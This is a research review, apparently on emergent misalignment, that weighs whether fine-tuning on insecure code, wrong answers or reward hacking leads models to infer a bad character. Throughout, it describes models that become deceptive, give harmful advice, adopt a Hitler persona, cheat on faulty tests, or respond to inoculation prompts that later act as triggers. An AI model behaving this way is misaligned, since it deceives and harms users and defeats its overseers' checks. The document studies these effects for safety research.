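Surprise is hard to separate from evidence of a bad character, because answers that suggest a bad character are also ones an aligned model would rarely give. The evidence is the answer's surprise under the aligned model minus its surprise if a bad character had given it. A good control would therefore use answers that are just as surprising under the aligned model but also unlikely from a bad character, such as correct advice in a bizarre format.

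### Insecure code as teaching material

Betley's team included a version of this test in their original work on emergent misalignment. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the answers were the same insecure programs as in the main data set, but the users asked for insecure code, in varied wording, and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. This data didn't cause broad misalignment, and Betley's team suggested this was because the request explains the code without any need to assume malicious intent.

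In the two-character model, this means that d is close to zero, because either character might help a teacher. The result supports persona inference, but it comes from a single dose, which can't distinguish weak evidence from none. If each example gave 0.001 nats of evidence for the bad character, that character's probability would be only 4% after 6,000 examples but 94% after 12,000. If the examples gave no evidence, doubling the data would not change the probability.

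Dubiński and colleagues found that the control works less well than it first appeared to. They fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the teaching data, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. When the researchers wrapped each question in text about preparing class materials, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone didn't cause the misbehavior.

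This counts against the simplest form of persona inference. If the teaching request removes the evidence of malice, the model has no reason to adopt a bad character in any setting, including when a prompt mentions a class. The result suggests learning tied to context, as in the mixing experiments. A defender can propose a character who misbehaves only in classroom settings, but innocent intent was supposed to explain the training data without such a character. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3% with the class wrapper and 0.4% with a coding template, so the original control may hold for that model.

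### Inoculation prompts

In 2025, Tan et al. and Wichers et al. turned the idea into a safety method called inoculation prompting. It adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior unsurprising, then removes the instruction when people use the model. Tan et al. trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models were less misaligned on the standard test. Persona inference explains this result simply. When the prompt tells the assistant to be evil, bad code is evidence that it follows instructions and only weak evidence about its usual character.

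The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, although the models still cheated. A model can therefore keep a narrow behavior without most of its broad effects, but this result doesn't establish why, because the same prompt also makes the behavior less surprising and provides a cue that is missing later.

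Tan and colleagues had already found that telling their models that they wrote insecure code brought the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could do the same. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The copies then gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described a truth-seeking AI or an honest assistant. Across all the prompts tested, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%. The honest and truth-seeking prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

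Their results with facts about Hitler are even harder to explain by the prompt's meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on these facts with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, which varied widely between training runs. Someone who understood the instruction would treat its opposite as a reason not to play Hitler, but a model that had linked the persona to a few words might respond to either version. The wording of the inoculation prompt also matters, since a different one suppressed the persona more cleanly and only very similar prompts restored it.

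Dubiński and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The better a prompt prevented misalignment during training, the more strongly it triggered misalignment afterwards, and the correlation was nearly perfect. This pattern follows directly if the model ties the behavior to the prompt, but persona inference can explain it only if the model learns a separate character for each prompt.

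Triggers were weaker when the training answers were less surprising. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When they tested it with the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Training it on false answers from Qwen3-32B instead raised this to 21.6%. In two open models trained on data at five levels of surprise, more surprising data led to more misalignment under the trigger. Both accounts predict this, because answers to which a model already assigns high probability in a given context provide little evidence and leave little error to correct.

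Adding reasoning to the training data also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt when its training data included reasoning before each false answer, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. This fits persona inference well, since a stated innocent motive should weaken the evidence that the speaker is dishonest. But longer training texts could also change what the model learns, so a fair comparison would include reasoning of the same length that gives no motive.

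### What the first training step reveals

Most of these experiments measure a model only after training, when a difference could come from evidence, surprise or context. Nadaf compared the first update to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from insecure code with the first update from identical code in the teaching-material data, to test whether the framing already affected the update's direction.

The measurement was again the margin between the log-probabilities of prepared misaligned and aligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf calculated how quickly the first update would raise this margin, using only the sign of each weight's gradient and not its size. A more surprising data set therefore can't produce a larger result just by producing larger gradients.

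The ordinary insecure-code data moved the margin further toward misalignment than the teaching data did in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only about 7% as large as the shift that the two data sets shared. Secure code fell between them and didn't differ reliably from the teaching data. Persona inference predicts this ordering, since neither secure code nor insecure code written for a class should suggest malice.

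Other comparisons weaken the finding. Ordinary helpful chat pushed the margin about 20% harder than insecure code did. When Nadaf broke the match between the requests and the insecure programs, the push was about 65% harder. The total push is therefore a poor guide to whether data will misalign a model, and only the paired comparison isolates the framing. Even there, the prompts differ in wording, which could change the direction of the update without conveying anything about intent.

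A separate test addresses the last concern with an inoculation framing, which makes the bad behavior unsurprising. This framing reduced the push toward misalignment by slightly more than the gap between the insecure and teaching data. Nadaf compared it with a scrambled framing of the same length, which had only about a tenth of the effect, so the framing's meaning or word order must matter, not just its length. But Nadaf ran this test only for the first update and didn't check whether the finished models behaved differently.

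For the teaching data, Nadaf did follow the models through training, but the judged answers didn't show the expected difference. The misalignment rate was 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching data, if anything higher than the 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary insecure code. The small effect at the first step supports persona inference, but it didn't lead to the behavioral difference that Betley's team found in a larger model.

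The margins provide something close to a dose-response curve. They rose by 37.4 nats in the first 20 updates on ordinary insecure code and by 34.5 on the teaching data. After 375 updates, the rises were 39.5 and 35.0. At 16 examples per update, nearly all of the rise happened within about 320 examples. Both curves leveled off early, at different heights. If the teaching examples had only provided weaker evidence, their curve should have lagged and then caught up. But most of the rise was a general effect of fine-tuning, which could easily hide a small curve that does follow the prediction.

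### Malicious, mistaken and dishonest answers

Researchers can also change the evidence by keeping the questions and changing the kind of person who would give the answers. Su and colleagues ran a test of this sort and found that malicious advice caused strong misalignment, while incorrect advice caused almost none. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 malicious answers for each of three subjects, including one expressing hope that a user's sore ankle would turn into chronic pain.

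An openly malicious answer is stronger evidence of a bad character than a mistaken one, so the result is in the direction that persona inference predicts. The malicious data also moved the model's activations further along a direction associated with evil. General knowledge declined after training on incorrect advice but not after training on malicious advice, so a loss of ability can't explain the misalignment.

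However, the experiment is a weak test of the rescaling prediction. A model could still learn the malicious phrases one at a time, and the judge counted only clear malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, not answers that were merely wrong. Wang and colleagues had found strong misalignment in GPT-4o after training on the same kind of incorrect advice. Su and colleagues measured only the end of training. If the prior odds were 1 to 10,000 and the threshold were above 6,000 examples, each incorrect answer would provide less than 0.0015 nats of evidence. Training on smaller doses of the malicious data would show how much more evidence each malicious answer provides.

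In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) varied what wrong answers imply about the speaker by making the answers wrong to different degrees. They asked a model to answer questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports incorrectly, then to rewrite its answers three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. One trivia answer at the lowest level put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers contained openly harmful advice.

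They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately, after removing the instruction to be wrong. For mathematics, 4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors, and more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment correlated strongly with how little the original model had believed the training answers.

Of the four later tests, this one best supports persona inference. An honest assistant sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes, but it would rarely give an absurd answer with complete confidence. In the two-character formula, the dose and the evidence per example appear only as a product, nd, so raising the evidence at a fixed dose should trace the same S-shaped curve as adding examples. The researchers describe a roughly linear relationship between belief and misalignment, but five levels per subject are too few to determine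 the curve's shape. The researchers also measured belief in the answers rather than how likely a good or bad character would be to give them.

Surprise is again a serious alternative explanation. An absurd answer is less probable under the original model, so training on it changes the weights more. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found little loss of general ability, so it is unlikely that training simply damaged the model. But they didn't compare the wrong answers with harmless answers that were equally surprising.

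Their experiment with single false facts addresses part of this problem. They chose 12 facts that the original model believed, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. One data set came from a model told to base its answers on a false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent description of a world in which the false version was true. They again removed the instructions before training, and the two sets covered the same kinds of questions at similar lengths.

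Models trained on the coherent story were less misaligned than those trained on the instructed lies for all 12 facts on the standard questions, and for 11 of the 12 on a second test. A linear readout of the models' activations suggested that they also accepted the false fact more fully. Among models trained on the instructed lies, misalignment rose with the remaining belief in the true fact, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier about Pluto. This fits the inference that a speaker who knowingly states a falsehood is dishonest, while one who believes it is only mistaken.

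Still, the belief measurement came after training, so it doesn't predict the result. The two sets also used noticeably different words. Projections of the data onto eight directions for traits such as dishonesty and evil were similar for both sets, even though one set caused more misalignment. If the projections measured the evidence each set gave about character, they should have differed too.

### Villain texts and answers written in a villain's voice

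A story about a villain needn't imply anything about its narrator. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether text on such subjects could misalign a model. They identified internal features that caused misalignment when strengthened, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many of these documents were about villains, domination or coercive control.

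The researchers filtered the documents, paired each one with a suitable request and removed web clutter while keeping the human author's content and tone. Three models trained on 500 or 1,000 of these pairs gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and 32% of the answers were incoherent in the run with that highest rate. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time.

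Persona inference can explain the difference if the synthetic answers sound like a bad assistant while the web texts sound like bloggers and fans of fiction. But accumulation makes a similar prediction, since the synthetic answers look more like the answers the test requires. The web texts also made the models less coherent, which could have hidden misalignment or prevented it from developing. Synthetic pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% misalignment in the same model, so the content mattered too.

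The result limits persona inference but doesn't refute it. Exposure to a bad character isn't enough, and a successful theory must explain why the form of the text matters. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the top documents for each of 23 features, without rewriting them, the target feature became more active in 21 cases. As in the mixing experiments, this increase didn't reliably produce the corresponding behavior.

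Vetter and colleagues varied the amount of data only for the human texts, and the two dataset sizes showed no consistent trend. For the synthetic pairs, they varied the learning rate. With the same training examples, Gemma 3's misalignment rate rose from 2.1% at the lowest learning rate to 7.1% and then 10.4% at higher ones. If the examples serve as evidence, then here too the share the model absorbs depends on the training settings.

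### Documents that recast cheating as helpful

The experiments so far change the examples or their prompts. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, instead tried to change what the model believed about a behavior before it learned it. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking (cheating to earn a reward) as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. If a model infers character from its own cheating, this belief should make cheating weaker evidence of malice.

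The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke more favorably about reward hacking, defended this view when challenged and judged its own cheating more kindly. The researchers then gave it programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models that hadn't read the documents. Runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten misalignment measures, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An inoculation prompt in the same setup kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

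This counts against a simple reading of persona inference, in which a model's stated beliefs determine what its behavior implies. Persona inference could still hold if the documents changed what the model said about cheating without changing the associations that training draws on. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. One document opens with a well-known story about an AI system that ignored a boat race to collect points, then explains why such behavior became useful. The corpus was also tiny compared with the pre-training data.

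A second experiment gives some support to persona inference. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. Learning to cheat doesn't normally make the Llama model more consequentialist, but it did after the model was trained on these documents. Training on the documents alone had no comparable effect. Persona inference predicts this result if the model has learned that cheaters tend to be consequentialists. But a learned association between the two topics could produce the same result without any representation of a cheater's character.

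Jose and Stastny also tracked misalignment during training. It rose as cheating began and leveled off once the models cheated almost all the time. Models that had read the documents started cheating sooner, so the same number of training steps doesn't mean the same dose. Plotting misalignment against the number of rewarded cheating answers would show whether each answer had a larger effect on models that had read the documents, or whether those models only started out more misaligned. On one of the tests, the documents raised misalignment before any cheating.

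### From endpoints to full curves

Few of these studies varied the number of training examples, so none of them tests the rescaling prediction directly.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Same training answers? | Measurements along a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley's team | Reason for requesting the code | Yes | None for this comparison |
| Nadaf | Reason for requesting the code | Yes | Six checkpoints in each run |
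| Su and colleagues | Malicious or incorrect advice | No | None |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Wrongness, or the story behind a false fact | No | Five levels of wrongness, one dose |
| Vetter and colleagues | Human text or synthetic answers | No | Two doses, human text only |
| Jose and Stastny | Documents read before training | No, the model generated them | Checkpoints in each run |

A full curve would show whether a new framing changes the threshold or the plateau. An endpoint near zero can mean that the model has not yet received enough evidence, that the examples provide none, or that the model has learned to misbehave only in a particular context. A developer who plans to use more of the same data would need to respond differently in each case.

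The most direct experiment would train separate models on different numbers of insecure programs, from a few hundred to more than 10,000, under three or four framings. Before training, the researchers would have the original model play each character to measure how much evidence each framing leaves in the code, and would record how surprising the code is. After training, they would test each model with and without its framing, using both log-probabilities and judged answers.

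If the model infers a character, the thresholds should be inversely proportional to the measured evidence, and the curves should coincide when plotted against that evidence in nats. If surprise drives the effect, the curves should line up better when plotted against the total initial error on the training answers. If the model has tied the behavior to its context, the curve for ordinary questions should level off early, while the curve for questions with the original framing keeps rising.

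## Spreading the data over domains and measuring several behaviors at once

Most dose-response curves plot a single rate of misbehavior, so they don't show whether lying, flattery and dangerous advice appear together or one after another. If one hidden character causes all these behaviors, they should appear at related doses whatever the training topic. If a model learns them separately, those most similar to the training data should appear first. Researchers can also keep the amount of bad data fixed and spread it over several subjects. If the model is inferring a character, this should make misbehavior broader, because bad answers in several fields rule out a character who gives bad answers in only one.

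### When each behavior should appear

Suppose researchers train models on either bad medical advice or insecure code, then measure two other behaviors, reckless financial advice and sabotaged spreadsheet formulas. Each behavior starts at log-odds of −9.21, or about one answer in 10,000. The table gives the number of training examples at which each behavior reaches half its maximum.

| Account | Medical training: financial advice | Medical training: spreadsheets | Code training: financial advice | Code training: spreadsheets |
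|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad character | 184 | 184 | 368 | 368 |
| One shared direction | 184 | 368 | 368 | 737 |
| Separate learning | 184 | 737 | 737 | 184 |

With one bad character, both behaviors depend on the same probability, so they rise together. The doses are higher for code because, under the table's assumptions, a program provides half as much evidence as a medical answer. With a shared direction, the spreadsheet behavior is half as sensitive to it, so it needs twice the dose after either kind of training. With separate learning, each example adds 0.05 nats to the behavior that resembles it and 0.0125 to the other, so the behavior that needs the smaller dose changes with the training topic.

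The ratio of the two doses is easier to test than the doses themselves. A lower learning rate might delay both behaviors, but it shouldn't change the ratio much. A ratio that stays the same across training topics would be evidence against the two behaviors being learned separately.

Measuring several behaviors at once would not show that the model infers a character. Persona inference depends on the log-odds of a bad character, and shared-direction learning depends on the model's position along an internal direction. Each is a single number. If each question has its own threshold on the log-odds scale, the two accounts predict exactly the same doses. They differ only in what changes the number, and measuring more behaviors can't reveal that.

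Even the comparison with separate learning can fail. If all the test questions are equally similar to the training data, separately learned behaviors will also rise together. And if evidence about a character carries over only partly from one topic to another, persona inference can make behaviors appear at different doses depending on the topic. The test works best when researchers have measured beforehand how similar each behavior is to each training set.

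### Eight behaviors in the same models

No published experiment seems to have measured the onset dose separately for each of several behaviors. In the closest results, from the curves described earlier, identity and alignment changed over the same range of doses of Hitler facts, and truthfulness declined in more runs than general alignment did.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility toward humans. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and tested the 104 resulting models on questions outside the training subject. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. They trained each model for one pass through its data and tested only the finished version, so the results can't show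 which behavior changed first.

The usual misalignment rate, measured on the standard eight questions, tracked the average change across behaviors well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it missed many differences in individual behaviors. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the standard questions across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18.

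If one number controlled every behavior, two data sets that changed a given model by the same amount should leave it with the same profile of behaviors. The pairs mix different original models, whose behaviors may differ in sensitivity, so this comparison exaggerates the conflict with that prediction. Each combination of model and data set also had only one training run.

A change shared by all behaviors can also look specialized if the behaviors start at different rates. In Gemma 4 31B, deception rose by 0.425 on average, while none of the other seven behaviors rose by more than 0.07. But the models already gave deceptive answers to roughly half or more of the relevant questions before fine-tuning. Increasing the log-odds by 0.9 nats would raise a behavior from 50% to 71%, a rise of 0.42 on this scale, but would raise a behavior that started at 1% to only 2.4%. Comparing changes in log-odds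 within each model would show whether the same increase fits all eight behaviors.

### One subject or four

Suppose researchers can fine-tune a model on 400 bad examples, either all from medicine or 100 each from medicine, finance, law and car maintenance. Assume that, relative to a good assistant, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 for a character who is bad everywhere and 4 to 10,000 for each of four characters who are bad in only one of these subjects. Each bad answer adds 0.05 nats to the log odds of every character who is bad in that subject.

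With 400 medical examples, the broad character and the medical one each gain 20 nats, so broad misbehavior levels off at 20%, as in the earlier example. With 100 examples in each subject, the broad character still gains 20 nats, but each narrow character gains only 5, because it would have answered well in the other three subjects.

| Total bad examples | Probability of "bad everywhere", one subject | Probability of "bad everywhere", four subjects |
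|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 200 | 18% | 68% |
| 300 | 20% | 99.7% |
| 400 | 20% | 100% |

Spreading the data helps only if the candidates include narrow characters. If the only candidates are a good assistant and one who is bad everywhere, 400 bad answers provide 20 nats of evidence however researchers distribute them. A character who is bad in exactly these four subjects would also fit the mixed data and would keep the plateau below 100%.

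Now suppose that the model learns behaviors separately and that each test question resembles one of the four subjects. Each training example adds 0.025 nats to the log-odds of a bad answer on questions from its own subject and nothing on the others. After 400 medical examples, the model gives bad answers to 69% of the medical questions, which make up a quarter of the test, so the overall rate is 17%. Spreading the 400 examples evenly over the four subjects adds only 2.5 nats on every question, and the overall rate falls to 0.1%.

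This prediction reverses with ten times as much data. If the model learns each subject separately, 4,000 medical examples affect only the medical questions, so the overall rate of bad answers can't exceed 25%, while 1,000 examples in each of the four subjects would make almost every answer bad. If spreading the data makes bad answers more widespread, that is therefore evidence against separate learning mainly at small doses. At large doses, researchers also need to know how many bad answers the separate lessons would produce together.

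The choice of single domain also matters when comparing it with a mixture. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found broad misalignment rates of 21.7% after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after financial advice and 6.4% after extreme-sports advice, while insecure code had almost no effect. The sports advice had the most explicit harm of the four, so more explicit harm didn't produce more misalignment. A mixture could produce more misalignment than the sports data because it includes some medical advice, so a fair test compares the mixture with each of its domains alone.

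### A fixed budget spread over four subjects

Nadaf ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each condition used 230,447 tokens of training answers, and a quarter of the mixture's tokens came from each subject. All conditions also had the same number of updates and the same number of tokens per update.

The main measure was the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers to questions outside the training subjects. It rose by 128.2 nats after training on the mixture, compared with 111.8 to 120.8 nats when all the training data came from a single subject. Spreading the data over subjects added about 11 nats on average.

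However, a quarter of the budget from one subject raised the measure by 108.6 to 122.9 nats, about as much as the full budget did. The experiment was therefore in the high-dose range, where separate learning can also predict that spreading the data produces more breadth. The effects of the four quarter budgets add up to 472.2 nats, far more than any of the models reached, so this sum isn't a useful benchmark.

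Nadaf instead trained a separate adapter on each quarter budget and added their weight changes. If what the adapters learned merely accumulates, this merged model should match one trained on the mixture. It reached 115.6 nats, 12.6 less than the model trained on the mixture (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0).

Variety alone might also make a model more likely to produce the misaligned answers. To check this, Nadaf trained a model on a harmless mixture of the same size, which combined secure code, correct medical advice and two sets of technical questions and answers. The log-probability of misaligned answers still rose by 115.2 nats, so the bad mixture's surplus was only 13.0 nats. The two surpluses are almost equal because the merged model and the harmless mixture happened to score almost the same, so they amount to a single check. Each is about a tenth of the total effect and well below the 47.3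 nats Nadaf had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect.

The result also depends on which answers the measure includes. Fine-tuning made the prepared aligned answers more likely too, by 83.9 nats after training on the mixture and 62.1 nats in the merged model. On the full margin, which subtracts this rise, the mixture scores 9.2 nats lower than the merged model (interval −12.9 to −5.4). It still scores higher than the harmless mixture, but its lead shrinks to 6.3 nats.

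Nadaf chose the log-probability of misaligned answers as the main measure before running the experiment, which guards against picking the more favorable result afterwards. But persona inference predicts that bad answers should become more likely relative to good ones, which is what the full margin measures. On the margin, the comparison with merging goes against the prediction. The margin is also an imperfect measure, since it rose by 38.0 nats after the harmless mixture, which hardly misaligned the model.

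Judged answers don't confirm the benefit of spreading the data either. The model trained on the bad mixture gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on the harmless mixture, so the bad content mattered. Models trained on single subjects averaged 15.4%, but the difference from the bad mixture could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A mixture of only code and financial advice reached 41.0%, although its log-probability surplus over merging was about zero.

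These results weakly support the idea that spreading the data over more subjects rules out narrow characters. The effect is far smaller than the change from 20% to 100% in the illustrative calculation. Nadaf also couldn't check whether the mixture was easier to learn, because the measurements of how well each model had learned its training task were unusable. Repeating the experiment with a few hundred examples would be more informative, because dilution predicts a clear decrease at that size.

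### Removing and adding a shared cause

Researchers can also test whether several behaviors share a cause by intervening on the suspected cause. Nadaf's candidate is the set of reckless-speaker directions described earlier, extracted separately for medicine, finance, sports and code before any fine-tuning. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Most of this overlap lay outside the directions for writing style. The model thus represents reckless speakers in different fields similarly before it is trained on any bad advice.

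Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning removed the broad misalignment and cut the trained behavior, bad financial advice, from 90% of answers to zero. Nadaf measured both behaviors with the same alignment score, so any change that improves all answers would remove both. The experiment can't show whether blocking removed a misaligned character or the ability to represent bad characters at all.

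Blocking the directions only while a fine-tuned model generated answers removed 36% of its misalignment. Either the model can misbehave through other mechanisms, or blocking is less effective during generation. When Nadaf instead prevented the weight updates from moving along the same directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

Pushing a model away from a bad direction can increase misalignment. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt report that when they did this while fine-tuning a smaller model, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push.

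The curve that rises to 45.4% came from adding the directions to the original model at strengths from 10% to 30% of the typical size of its activations. At 30%, the model misbehaved more than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. At 50%, fewer than one answer in 20 was coherent, so the curve can't continue much further.

If each increase in strength added the same amount to the log-odds, the curve would be logistic. Instead, the last three increases added about 3.0, 1.4 and 1.2 nats. Averaging over questions with different thresholds could cause this flattening, although the 3.0 depends on a starting rate of only 0.3%. Separate curves for each question would help with the onset test. If fine-tuning moves the model along the injected directions, answers to the questions should turn bad in the same order whether researchers increase the injected strength or the training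 dose.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated broad misbehavior from narrow misbehavior. They used a fine-tuned model's bad answers on one subject to find individual weights in the original model that made those answers more likely but mattered little for ordinary tasks. When they set these weights to zero before fine-tuning, the models still learned the bad advice but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. In most cases, zeroing weights found with one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Zeroing random weights had no such effect.

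If the model learned each behavior entirely separately, there would be no reason for the spillover from medical and financial advice to depend on the same few weights. The result also suggests that a model can learn the narrow task without the spillover. But it doesn't establish whether the weights help represent a bad character, increase harmful content directly, or do something else.

Bad advice and insecure code don't always make a model worse in the same way, so a single shared direction can't explain every case. Nadaf found similar internal shifts in three fine-tuned models, but all three had learned from bad advice. Li and colleagues compared models trained on advice with models trained on code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the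 medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

### Whether the changes form one character

A model that has inferred it is a bad assistant might describe itself as one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six data sets. Each model was shown descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI, then asked which it resembled more.

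| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models also differed in which answers they identified as their own. The researchers paired each model's actual answer with an alternative. When the actual answer was harmful, the financial model chose it 99% of the time and the insecure-code model chose it 14% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

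Persona inference can accommodate these results if the data sets suggest different characters. For example, a corrupt lawyer might harm clients while claiming to be honest, and a reckless financial adviser might be open about being reckless. But nobody predicted which character each data set would suggest.

The results are harder to explain with a single shared direction, because behaviors should then appear in the same order after any training. Legal training made the model harmful without making it describe itself as misaligned, while sports training led to a similar level of harm and did make the model describe itself that way. This suggests that at least two internal quantities are involved. A preliminary analysis of activations supports this, since the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. However, the harm rates are close to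 their ceiling, which could hide differences in how far each model had moved.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters. In its tests, models answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four families of models, the stability of repeated answers fell by 75% on average. Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings, to 48%, and reduced stability by 60% across the families, so neither change is specific to harmful data.

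Larger swings were more specific to insecure code. GPT-4o's ratings for the same persona and question varied by at least four points on a six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases after fine-tuning on insecure code, but in only two after fine-tuning on secure code. The model got a perfect score on a simple instruction-following test, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the swings.

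These tests asked the models to play other people, so they don't measure how stable the assistant's new character is. But if training changes how the model represents each character, evidence measured in the original model becomes less accurate as the dose increases.

A misaligned model may only be playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a simple readout of a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The copies took on these identities almost every time, but the scores for statements that people of the period wrongly believed rose by only 0.05.

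In an emergently misaligned copy, false statements about historical atrocities and the people responsible moved by 0.28, although it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. This copy maintained false statements 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the copies that played historical figures. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve more than the role-play that ordinary persona training produces.

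That isn't enough to call it a change of character. A more intensive character-training method moved the readout by 0.12, and those models stood by their false statements 62% of the time, so training a persona can produce some of the same effects. The comparison also used different statements for historical figures and misaligned models. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the readout may reflect how coherent or likely a statement seems rather than whether the model believes it.

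### Spillover that depends on the task

Similarity mattered more in the experiments by Askin and colleagues, where the spread of misalignment depended more on the kind of task than on the subject. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, misalignment spread strongly from bad advice to bad tutoring and from bad tutoring to bad advice, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

The researchers found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two acceptable, harmless answers. After the model had learned to prefer one, they trained it to give the other for a single combination of subject and task. The switch spread more strongly to more similar combinations, and similarity of task mattered more than similarity of subject. Since the data contained no speakers with moral traits, graded spillover doesn't require a bad character.

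The switch also spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. Both accounts can explain this, because an unexpected answer on a familiar task is stronger evidence and produces a larger training error.

Because the task matters, experiments that spread data over domains should vary the task as well as the subject. Three of the four subjects in Nadaf's mixture used the advice format. Adding more subjects in that format would rule out a character who is bad only in medicine, but not one who is bad only when giving advice. Dividing a few hundred bad examples among advice, tutoring, critique and summaries would test both possibilities. Persona inference predicts that this mixture would cause broader misbehavior than the same number of advice examples alone, while diluted learning predicts less.
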